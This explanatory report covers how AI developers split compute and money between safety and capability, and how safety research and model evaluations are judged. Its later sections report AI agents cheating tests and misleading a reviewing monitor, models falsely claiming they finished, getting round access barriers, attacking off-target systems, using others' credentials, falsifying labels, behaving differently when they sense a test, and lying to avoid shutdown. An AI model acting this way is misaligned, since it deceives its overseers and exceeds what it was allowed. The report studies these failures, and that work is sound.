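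OpenAI later disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cyberattack. A count of safety team members would show a loss even if they all kept doing the same work. But a reorganisation can also hide a real cut, because it is hard to see how much of a biologist's week still goes to testing models. A survey of how researchers spend their time would be more informative than an organisation chart.

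### Computing power

The most detailed public accounts are Anthropic's. In October 2026 the company filed a registration statement, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from it that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The remainder, at least 73% in that half-year, covers capability research, safety research, and use of Claude by staff and free users. The 73% is therefore an upper limit on capability research only if paying customers accounted for the full 27%.

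Anthropic separately estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. Safety's share of all compute must be smaller. It would be about 4.4% if research took 73% of the total, and 3% if research took half. Staff labelled the work as best they could, but Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool, which it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so a difference between 5% and 7% means little.

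The figures for OpenAI are less complete. Gan cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but these don't separate safety from capability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety.

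A pause in capability work does not automatically move chips to safety research, so a developer that wants them used there has to assign them. On 7 August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, then its strongest unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities, and moved it into more secure environments. Over the next week the computing allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The allocation for other classes of model rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

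Whether a company counts monitoring as safety can change its safety share more than any transfer of staff. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports on new checks at OpenAI. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute, five of them for safety research, and then adds monitoring that takes another 20. Safety research now has 5 units out of 120, or about 4%. If the company counts monitoring as safety, the share is 25 out of 120, or about 21%. Both reduce risk, but monitoring mostly protects against today's models, while research may help with next year's. If the company reported only the 21%, outsiders might not notice if it cut its research.

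### Money and publications

Spending is growing so fast that safety's share of it and the amount spent on safety can give opposite impressions. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Gan. If safety's share stayed constant, the company could truthfully say that its safety spending had quadrupled, even though its priorities had not changed.

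A total for the whole field would also have to include philanthropic grants and public research money. These pay for much smaller projects than a company's training runs, but often for work that no company has a commercial reason to do. Adding up the sources is difficult because the same money may be counted more than once, as when a foundation's grant enters a university's budget and the university spends it on computing time from a company.

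Counting a company's papers is easy, but it can overstate how much of the company's research is about safety, because companies have reasons to publish safety results and keep capability methods secret. Suppose a company publishes 30 papers on safety and 30 on capability, and keeps another 240 capability results to itself. Safety would then make up half of its published papers but only 10% of its research.

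### Three proposals for a fixed share

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which is the best-known target. The case for such a large share is that the safety problems are unsolved and get harder as models get stronger, and that a small team cannot keep up with a large and growing effort to make models stronger.

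However, the figure of a third is a judgement about priorities and doesn't follow from any estimate of what safety research achieves. It would seem wasteful to someone who expects alignment to be easy and too little to someone who expects it to take decades. The target also includes "ethical use", so a company could reach it partly through work on fairness or privacy rather than alignment. A company at 6% would need to do more than five times as much safety research on the same total budget, and it might not have enough experienced people to use the extra chips well, at least in the first year.

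OpenAI's July 2023 target was 20%, but of a different quantity. The company pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Suppose it had 100 units in 2023, set aside 20 for the whole period, and doubled its total every year. By the fourth year it would have 800 units, and the 20 would be 2.5% of them. A pledge based on compute at the date of signing is easier to budget for, but it becomes a smaller share of the total as the models become more dangerous. Fortune (2024) reported in May of that year that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge.

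A third proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, sets minimum shares of a company's compute for customers as well as for safety. It suggests 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. The minimum for customers lets the company keep earning money from its existing models while reducing the compute available for building new ones. The company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profit safety groups.

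The group expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects include both. It would therefore require companies to publish, with limited exceptions, the code and results of the work they count towards the minimum. A company that used the safety compute for capability research would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with all its competitors. However, researchers may avoid testing their company's production methods, which most need testing, if they would then have to publish them. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability. It would raise the minimum to about 25% once the arrangement produced more safety than capability.

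The customer minimum has a loophole too. A company could sell computing time to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data, and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would let auditors check.

A hypothetical developer with 100 units of compute shows how the three targets differ. It uses 50 units for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers, so safety gets 5% of all compute but 9% of research compute. The third of research compute that Bengio and colleagues asked for would be about 18 units. The AI Futures Project's minimum would be 25 units, and OpenAI's 20% pledge would be 2.5 units after three doublings of compute. On this reading, the developer already exceeds OpenAI's pledge but gives safety little more than a quarter of what Bengio and colleagues asked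 for.

Another target doesn't specify a share. Casper and Mindermann write that the meeting behind their document was intended to encourage enough investment for safety research to keep pace with capabilities. If this means that both budgets should grow at the same rate, a developer spending 5% on safety would stay at 5%. If it means that safety knowledge should advance as fast as the dangers do, the share may have to rise steeply. They add that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods. Companies therefore also have to use what researchers have already found, which a share of the research budget does not measure.

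### How much a whole society should spend

None of these targets is based on a comparison between the cost of safety work and the value of the risk reduction it brings. Charles Jones, the economist who studied the trade-off between growth and extinction risk, made that comparison in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He ends the paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

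Economists usually approach such questions using the value of a statistical life. If each person in a town of 100,000 would pay £50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the town would pay £5 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is £5 million. Spending that reduces a risk is worth V × r × e per person, where V is the value of a statistical life, r is the risk of death and e is the fraction of that risk the spending removes.

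In an invented example, V is $10 million, the risk that AI kills everyone over the next 20 years is 1%, and income per person is $80,000 a year. Removing the whole risk is worth $100,000 per person, or more than a year's income. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, about 6% of income. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, that reduction would be worth $1,000 a year, or a little over 1% of income.

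This gives the most that people should be willing to pay for a whole programme. The best amount is usually lower, because later spending tends to achieve less. Suppose the first $10,000 per person cuts the risk from 1% to 0.7%, the second to 0.55% and the third to 0.48%. The reductions are worth $30,000, $15,000 and $7,000, so people should pay for only the first two.

The method supports large sums even if the risk is small and future generations are given no weight. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, 1% of income is $300 billion a year, more than 13 times what Anthropic was spending on compute in mid-2026. But the calculation depends on e, the fraction of the risk that money can remove, and nobody has measured it for AI safety research. If extra money mostly hired people to repeat existing work, e would be close to zero and so would the justified spending. The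 method also applies the value people place on small individual risks to the death of everyone at once, which they may regard very differently.

### Gan's model of one developer

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a narrower choice. A developer that has decided to give safety more compute must take it either from capability research or from customers.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, the developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and the period lasts 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months. Stronger models also speed up research, by up to ten times at the end of the period.

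The pace of capability research varies with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so a developer needs four times the compute to double the pace. If total compute doubles every six months and capability research gets a constant share, the pace doubles every 12 months, even before counting the help from stronger models.

Suppose the developer raises safety from 5% to 15%. If it takes the ten points from customers, capability research still has its 50% and the period still lasts 18 months. If it takes them from research, the research share falls to 40%, and the pace at any given moment and level of capability falls to √(40/50), or about 89% of what it would have been. One might expect this cut of about 11% to stretch 18 months to 20. The delay is shorter because the developer reaches the later stages when it has more chips. With m for the fraction of the original pace, the model gives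 a finishing time of

12 × log₂(1 + (2^1.5 − 1)/m) months.

The term 2^1.5 − 1, about 1.83, is all the research the developer needs to finish, based on 18 months of growth at one doubling a year. With m = 0.894, finishing it takes 19.3 months, so the extra safety compute delays the developer by about five or six weeks.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would affect progress. Cutting capability research from 50% to 5% reduces the pace to about 32% of the original, and the period lasts about 33 months. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, which raises the pace to about 45% and shortens the period to about 28 months. This spillover removes a third of the delay.

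In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger in every later month. Half of the learning at the original 5% share needs no special compute, because the developer learns something from studying the models it runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so tripling the share from 5% to 15% multiplies the rate of learning by ½ + ½√3, or about 1.37. After 18 months at the 5% share, the monthly danger is about 21% of what it would have been without any safety knowledge, compared with about 12% at the 15% share.

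Gan caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the value they would have received during the period, or about two months of service. This cap allows a constant safety share of almost 15%. The table shows the chance of losing control of AI under four ways of dividing the compute.

| Allocation | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
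| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 months | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 18 months | 57.7% |
| Research pays, constant share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 19.2 months | 54.8% |
| Customers pay, most of it early | 50% | over a third at first, then falling to 5% | the rest | 18 months | 51% |

If customers can never use more than 45% of the compute, the best constant allocation takes compute for safety from capability research. This carries slightly less risk than taking a constant share from customers, because the delay in capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. Giving safety more compute early is better than either constant allocation, because knowledge gained in the first month reduces danger in every later month, and customers lose less while the developer has few chips and weaker models.

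### What the risk figures depend on

The 75% in the first row is an assumption that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example" while stressing that it was highly uncertain. Gan also tries a starting 25% chance of catastrophe, which early safety spending, paid for by customers, reduces to 14%. In both cases the policy removes about half of the danger that adds up over the period, so the proportion is a more useful result than either pair of percentages.

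That proportion also comes from an assumption. The AI Futures Project guessed that regulation based on safety assessments might lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the period, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. His results assume that safety research is this productive, so they aren't independent evidence that it is.

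The results are much worse under less favourable assumptions. If safety knowledge only partly carries over to stronger models, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 87%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% reduces it only to 77%. If the danger per month stays high after the period ends, the same share leaves the risk at 99%. In these cases, continuing would be reckless even if a developer spent three times as much on safety.

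The advice to spend early can also be disputed. In the baseline, a month of safety research is equally productive whether researchers study a weak model or a strong one. The AI Futures Project thinks time is much more valuable late in the process, when stronger AI systems can help with alignment, and criticises constant compute shares for gaining most of their extra time too early. Gan finds that raising safety spending over time, relative to service for customers, could make sense only if safety research became at least three times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough. Someone who expects aligned AI systems to speed up safety research tenfold could reasonably save much of the compute for later, provided those systems are trustworthy by then.

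### What decides who should pay

Moving compute from customers to safety research reduces their service now. Moving it from capability research hurts them later, by delaying both better models and the chips that will become available when that research finishes. A restaurant renovating half its kitchen faces a similar choice when it needs staff for fire-safety work. Using cooks means fewer meals tonight, while using builders delays the opening of the full kitchen, which matters only if there are enough diners to need it.

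In Gan's baseline, compute for safety should come from customers' share if customers could use nearly all the freed chips at once, as they might when demand exceeds supply. It should also come from capability research if customers' share would stay at 45%, for instance because the chips suit training better than service. The two sources are equally good choices when customers can use about 63.5% of the compute after the period ends.

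Whether extra safety compute should come from capability research or from customers can depend on research's current share of compute, because removing one percentage point from a large share slows progress less than removing it from a small one. If research takes more than 64% of compute, the extra should come from research, however much compute customers can use later. If research takes less than 42%, it should come from customers, even if they cannot use the freed chips later. Gan concludes that Anthropic, with at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers, should take the extra from capability research. This is reasonable but not certain, because some of the 73% serves free users and staff, so the true research share might be below 64%. The 2025 figure, at least 62%, was just below the 64% threshold.

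The speed of capability research may depend on compute more or less than the square-root rule assumes. If progress depends mainly on ideas and hardly on chips, the chips for safety should come from capability research, since taking them would delay it little. If halving the chips nearly halves the pace, they should come from those used to serve customers. Nobody outside the companies can measure this well, and it may change as AI does more of the research.

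The best source of chips for safety also depends on how much customers value the service they lose. The square-root rule applies to customers too, so the first chips they lose are worth less to them than the last. A larger safety programme leaves customers with little more to spare, and once they are giving up about 30% of their service over the period, capability research becomes the better source in every case. If the value of extra service falls faster than the square-root rule assumes, the switch to capability research should come sooner. If safety research achieves very little, slowing down mostly prolongs exposure to dangerous models, and the chips should come from customers instead.

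People often argue about the starting risk and the length of the takeoff period, but these hardly affect the choice of where extra safety compute should come from. The choice is the same for starting risks of 25% and 75%, and changing the takeoff period to nine or 36 months does not reverse it. People who disagree strongly about either could therefore agree on that choice.

The model has only one developer and represents its rivals as a 12-month limit on delay, so the rivals do not react to what the developer does. A real company that took compute from research might lose its lead, and Gan suggests that Anthropic holds compute back from customers partly because it values staying ahead. His measure of service also leaves out prices, so it does not show how either choice would affect a company's revenue.

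Gan's last exercise tests what happens if a developer must fix its shares before it knows how safety research works. He tries 13 possibilities, including high and low productivity and safety work that also advances capability. Without such spillover, a constant share chosen in advance gives a risk within 0.15 percentage points of what the developer could have reached with full knowledge, at the budget used above. With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because a developer that knew its safety work also sped up capability could put the spare time and service into more safety research. In this exercise, finding out how much a safety project adds to capability is worth more than finding out whether safety research is unusually unproductive.

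## Choosing research that adds more to safety than to capability

A developer can triple its safety budget and end up no safer if the new research speeds up its capability work just as much. Even research with no direct use in capability work can have this effect, because a better-behaved model brings in more revenue, which buys chips for the next one.

### Learning from human feedback

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The second model then scores the main model's answers during training. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human comparisons and no formula for a good backflip. Safety researchers liked it because people can often recognise what they want without being able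 to define it.

The method turned out to be very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Models trained this way also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

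Critics conclude that safety researchers supplied what was needed to turn an erratic text predictor into a mass-market product, and so helped start the current race. They add that the method rewards answers people approve of, which may not be true or good for them. Casper and Mindermann describe how a chatbot trained for approval can learn to pander to its users. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed this fault in a version of GPT-4o, which then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

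Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that companies would soon have made their models useful by other means, such as training on examples of good answers, so the method brought the boom forward only a little. He added that researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study how it fails and develop better ones.

The two readings differ mainly over what would have happened otherwise, which can't be tested. There is strong evidence that human feedback made models more useful, but only weak evidence that it will keep much stronger models safe, because people can't reliably choose the better of two answers they don't understand.

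### Four questions about a project

A funder can apply this case to other projects by asking what each one adds to safety and to capability, whether developers would do it anyway for profit, and whether its methods will still work on stronger models.

On the invented scale, a developer had to keep its capability frontier below the edge of its safety range. Suppose a project on following long instructions raises the edge by 6 points and the frontier by 5, so the margin grows by 1. An alarm that detects agents tampering with logs costs the same and raises the edge by only 3, but it doesn't move the frontier. The alarm is the better choice because the margin grows by 3, even though it adds half as much to safety. If product teams would have done the instruction project within a year anyway, paying for it from the safety budget only brings it forward. But the alarm's 3 points are worth little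 if it stops working on the next generation of models.

Companies adopt profitable safety methods without being told to, and their competitors copy them, so commercial value isn't a reason to oppose a project. But it is a reason to save scarce safety money for work that nobody else will pay for. Requiring that safety research add nothing to capability would rule out a lot of good research, since almost anything that makes a model more dependable makes it more useful.

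### Comparing safety scores with general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to answer the question about capability by measurement. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They then calculated the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models, and used it as each model's capability score. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores.

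Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the same models on safety benchmarks and compared these rankings with the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the more capable model is always the safer one, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and the researchers counted any correlation below 0.40 as low.

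| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as organ transplants | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resists jailbreaks, prompts written to get past safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
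| Does not repeat the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability. A company could raise its score on these by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". They recommend that safety researchers focus on problems that persist or get worse as models grow.

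Whether a safety measure also tracks capability can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60%. A common measure called the Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better. It gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. For language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, but only 0.20 with a measure that isolates calibration.

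The study compares different models and doesn't test what a particular method does to one model. A technique could make a model more honest without making it more capable, even if honesty and capability usually rise together. The study also leaves out fields without established benchmarks, including research on models' internal workings. The result for weapons knowledge is close to true by definition, because the benchmark measures danger by how much a model knows. Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, but correlations among 26 models are far from enough to establish that.

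### What later studies confirmed and disputed

Later work supports the claim that capability alone does not make models behave safely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents turn to dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had examined the same kind of vote as a measure of alignment, while *PropensityBench* uses it as a measure of capability, so researchers have not settled which benchmarks measure safety and which measure capability.

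Other results give reason to be cautious about any single correlation. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether recorded agent behaviour was unsafe. Models' R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their general knowledge under the official scoring formula, but only 0.16 when the score counted just how often a model correctly cleared harmless behaviour. That second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. Under the official formula, a model that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models with valid results. Wang and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they ran each model only once per benchmark.

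A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that many of the benchmarks that didn't correlate with capability also barely correlated with one another, except for three on jailbreaks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that, across 56 benchmarks, capability tests with the same label ranked models similarly, while tests that shared the label "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often did not. This may be because these properties have several parts, rather than because the tests are bad. An improvement in one safety score is therefore weak evidence to a funder that a model is safer.

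### False statements, deception and stolen weights

A project to reduce false statements by models does badly on the four questions. It adds something to safety, because wrong answers can hurt people, but capability researchers also work on accuracy. Customers pay for accuracy, and scores tend to rise with scale. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier models invent fewer facts than they used to. A safety team could still usefully work on getting models to express uncertainty when they lack the answer, since a more accurate model is not automatically well calibrated.

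Detecting deception is a different problem from correcting factual errors. Casper and Mindermann call a model dishonest when it asserts something contrary to what it internally treats as true, and incompetent when its internal assessment is wrong. Better information would help a model that has the wrong date for a safety inspection. But if it has the right date and gives another to avoid a shutdown, developers need a lie detector, and more knowledge might only make the model better at lying. Such a detector would add a lot to safety and little to capability. Companies have some commercial reason to build one, but less reason to look for rare lies that customers never notice.

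Deception research is promising, but it may not work on stronger models. Some models can already tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. The testing group Apollo Research saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Accuracy research, by contrast, is likely to succeed but also likely to happen anyway.

Securing a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, improves safety and adds almost nothing to capability. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. Companies already do some of this security work to protect their investment, but a company that would lose £1 billion from a theft has no commercial reason to prevent a further £10 billion of damage to everyone else. Locks and access controls protect a stronger model about as well as a weaker one, unless the model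 itself can break them.

However, security does not align a model, and what it protects loses value over time. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Preventing a theft may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year. That delay is still useful if people spend it preparing.

### What the Singapore Consensus puts first

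The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Casper and Mindermann, names three research priorities as critical after the past year's developments. The first is preventing misuse, especially for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and sexual imagery made without consent, and preparing society for misuse that isn't prevented. The second is the safety of open-weight models. The third is testing, aligning and controlling systems that resist oversight, for instance by behaving well only when they are being tested.

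Several of the proposed projects do well on the four questions. Filtering text about biological hazards out of a model's training data removes a narrow ability and adds nothing a product team wants. In one 2025 experiment, filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training did. "Unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, has done worse. Even the versions designed to resist tampering fail within a few hundred steps of retraining meant to restore the knowledge. Companies can also share data filters without giving up much competitive advantage.

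Other priorities overlap with commercial work. Casper and Mindermann describe progress on reliable, secure agents as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard", because doubts about reliability deter customers. Companies will pay for much of this research themselves. The science of child safety is fairly mature, but common standards and adoption are missing. The list doesn't rank projects by spillover, so funders still have to judge what each would add to existing work.

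### AI systems that do safety research

If safety research is short of people, AI systems might do more of it. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described in *A3* an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human involvement. In April, Anthropic (2026) asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether models that help build their successors could help alignment researchers in the same way.

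The largest test came in August, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open-weight models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task) and concealing uncertainty.

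For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor that checked for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

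Chen and colleagues scored each method on how far it closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Going from 60% to 94%, for example, closes 85% of the gap. They combined the scores from all the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on one and neglecting the others. They rejected methods that clearly weakened the model's knowledge, maths skills or ability to follow instructions.

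The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each one, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding training, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight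 hours.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted one version of each idea and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen the score might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. More interestingly, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

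Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A score of 65% is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

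The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they misled the reviewer about a forbidden plan. These are only the cases the monitor caught, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide, as Chen and colleagues note. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. The original post was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

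### Whether automated research favours safety

The hope that thousands of cheap agents could let safety catch up with capability depends on AI speeding up safety research more than capability research. But the same arrangement would work equally well with programming tests in place of safety benchmarks, and there is a good argument that AI speeds up capability research more.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why progress in alignment is harder to check than progress in capability. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something terrible if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Chen and colleagues share part of this worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour,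 but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

Suppose AI makes 90% of the work in capability research ten times faster, but only 60% of the work in safety research, because people still have to judge the rest. Overall, capability research then becomes about 5.3 times faster and safety research about 2.2 times faster. Safety falls further behind even though both have the same tools. To keep the two in their old proportion, the company would have to put about 2.4 times as much effort into safety.

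Bowkis and colleagues are more worried that people will believe a wrong answer. They argue that this could happen even if no agent sabotages research on purpose. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch cheating and false claims fairly easily in code, but would find it much harder to catch them in an argument about how a future model will behave.

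AI agents with the same training may share blind spots. If ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same assumption and fail only when it is wrong, the chance is still 10%. A company that mistook the second case for the first would greatly underestimate the risk. Using teams of agents may add another problem, since Anthropic has found that they can produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

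Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions, but they think errors in automated research will be harder to find. They see two possible remedies, neither of which is ready. One is to train agents on tasks people can check and predict how well the skill carries over to tasks they can't. The other is to split hard judgements into parts that people can assess.

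Automated research already looks worth funding for known faults that several good tests can detect, because little is lost when an idea fails and people can check the successes. The case for using it to decide whether a new model is safe to build or release is much weaker, because a mistake could be permanent. A developer can still shift the balance towards safety by giving its automated researchers safety problems first and keeping human experts for the judgements that nobody can yet automate.

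## Checking how far developers understand their models

The safety of building or releasing a new model depends partly on how well people understand it, and that understanding can be tested. A developer that understands a model can predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried, explain why, and change the behaviour by changing its cause. If the developer predicts that an agent will respect access barriers in 95% of cases but it does so in only 60%, the developer did not understand it, however convincing the explanation was. The evidence comes from the model's behaviour in tests, its written chain of thought and its internal workings.

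### Behaviour in tests

Researchers test behaviour by setting a task that tempts the model to do something wrong, running it many times and counting the failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September release, compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When an agent doing office work met a barrier such as an access error, Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises, with an easier target nearby that was not part of the assignment. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

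If something never happens in n independent runs, its true rate is very likely below 3/n, but it may not be zero. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated data-labelling task, and the model falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below about 0.015%. The instructions in those runs explained what harm false labels would do. Without that explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs.

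The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the wording of the instructions mattered much more in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Someone who had tested only the clearer wording would have underestimated the rate of attacks under the vaguer wording by a factor of 30.

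Fixed tests are most useful for comparing models on a known fault. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company also uses auditing agents to find unknown faults. These agents keep changing a task in response to what the model does, and they have caught models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user.

### Models that recognise a test

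Test awareness, which had already made Apollo's tests of Claude 4.6 unreliable, was also common in Astra. At one high setting for reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, said on its podcast that the testers "couldn't tell whether Astra was safe". That claim is broader than Apollo's, which was about the value of its own tests.

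In November, OpenAI reported that six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In real work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. These rates and Apollo's come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend. But OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

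A model that recognises when it is being tested can look safer even if its behaviour in real tasks hasn't changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, researchers will measure a rate of 1%, and if it recognises 84%, they will measure about 0.3%. Researchers cannot simply correct for this, because published rates of test recognition count only the suspicions that a model writes down.

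Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how people will grade or monitor them respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. OpenAI thinks this depends partly on how a model interprets the purpose of the test. For instance, a model might treat a barrier in a test as a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped to rank them.

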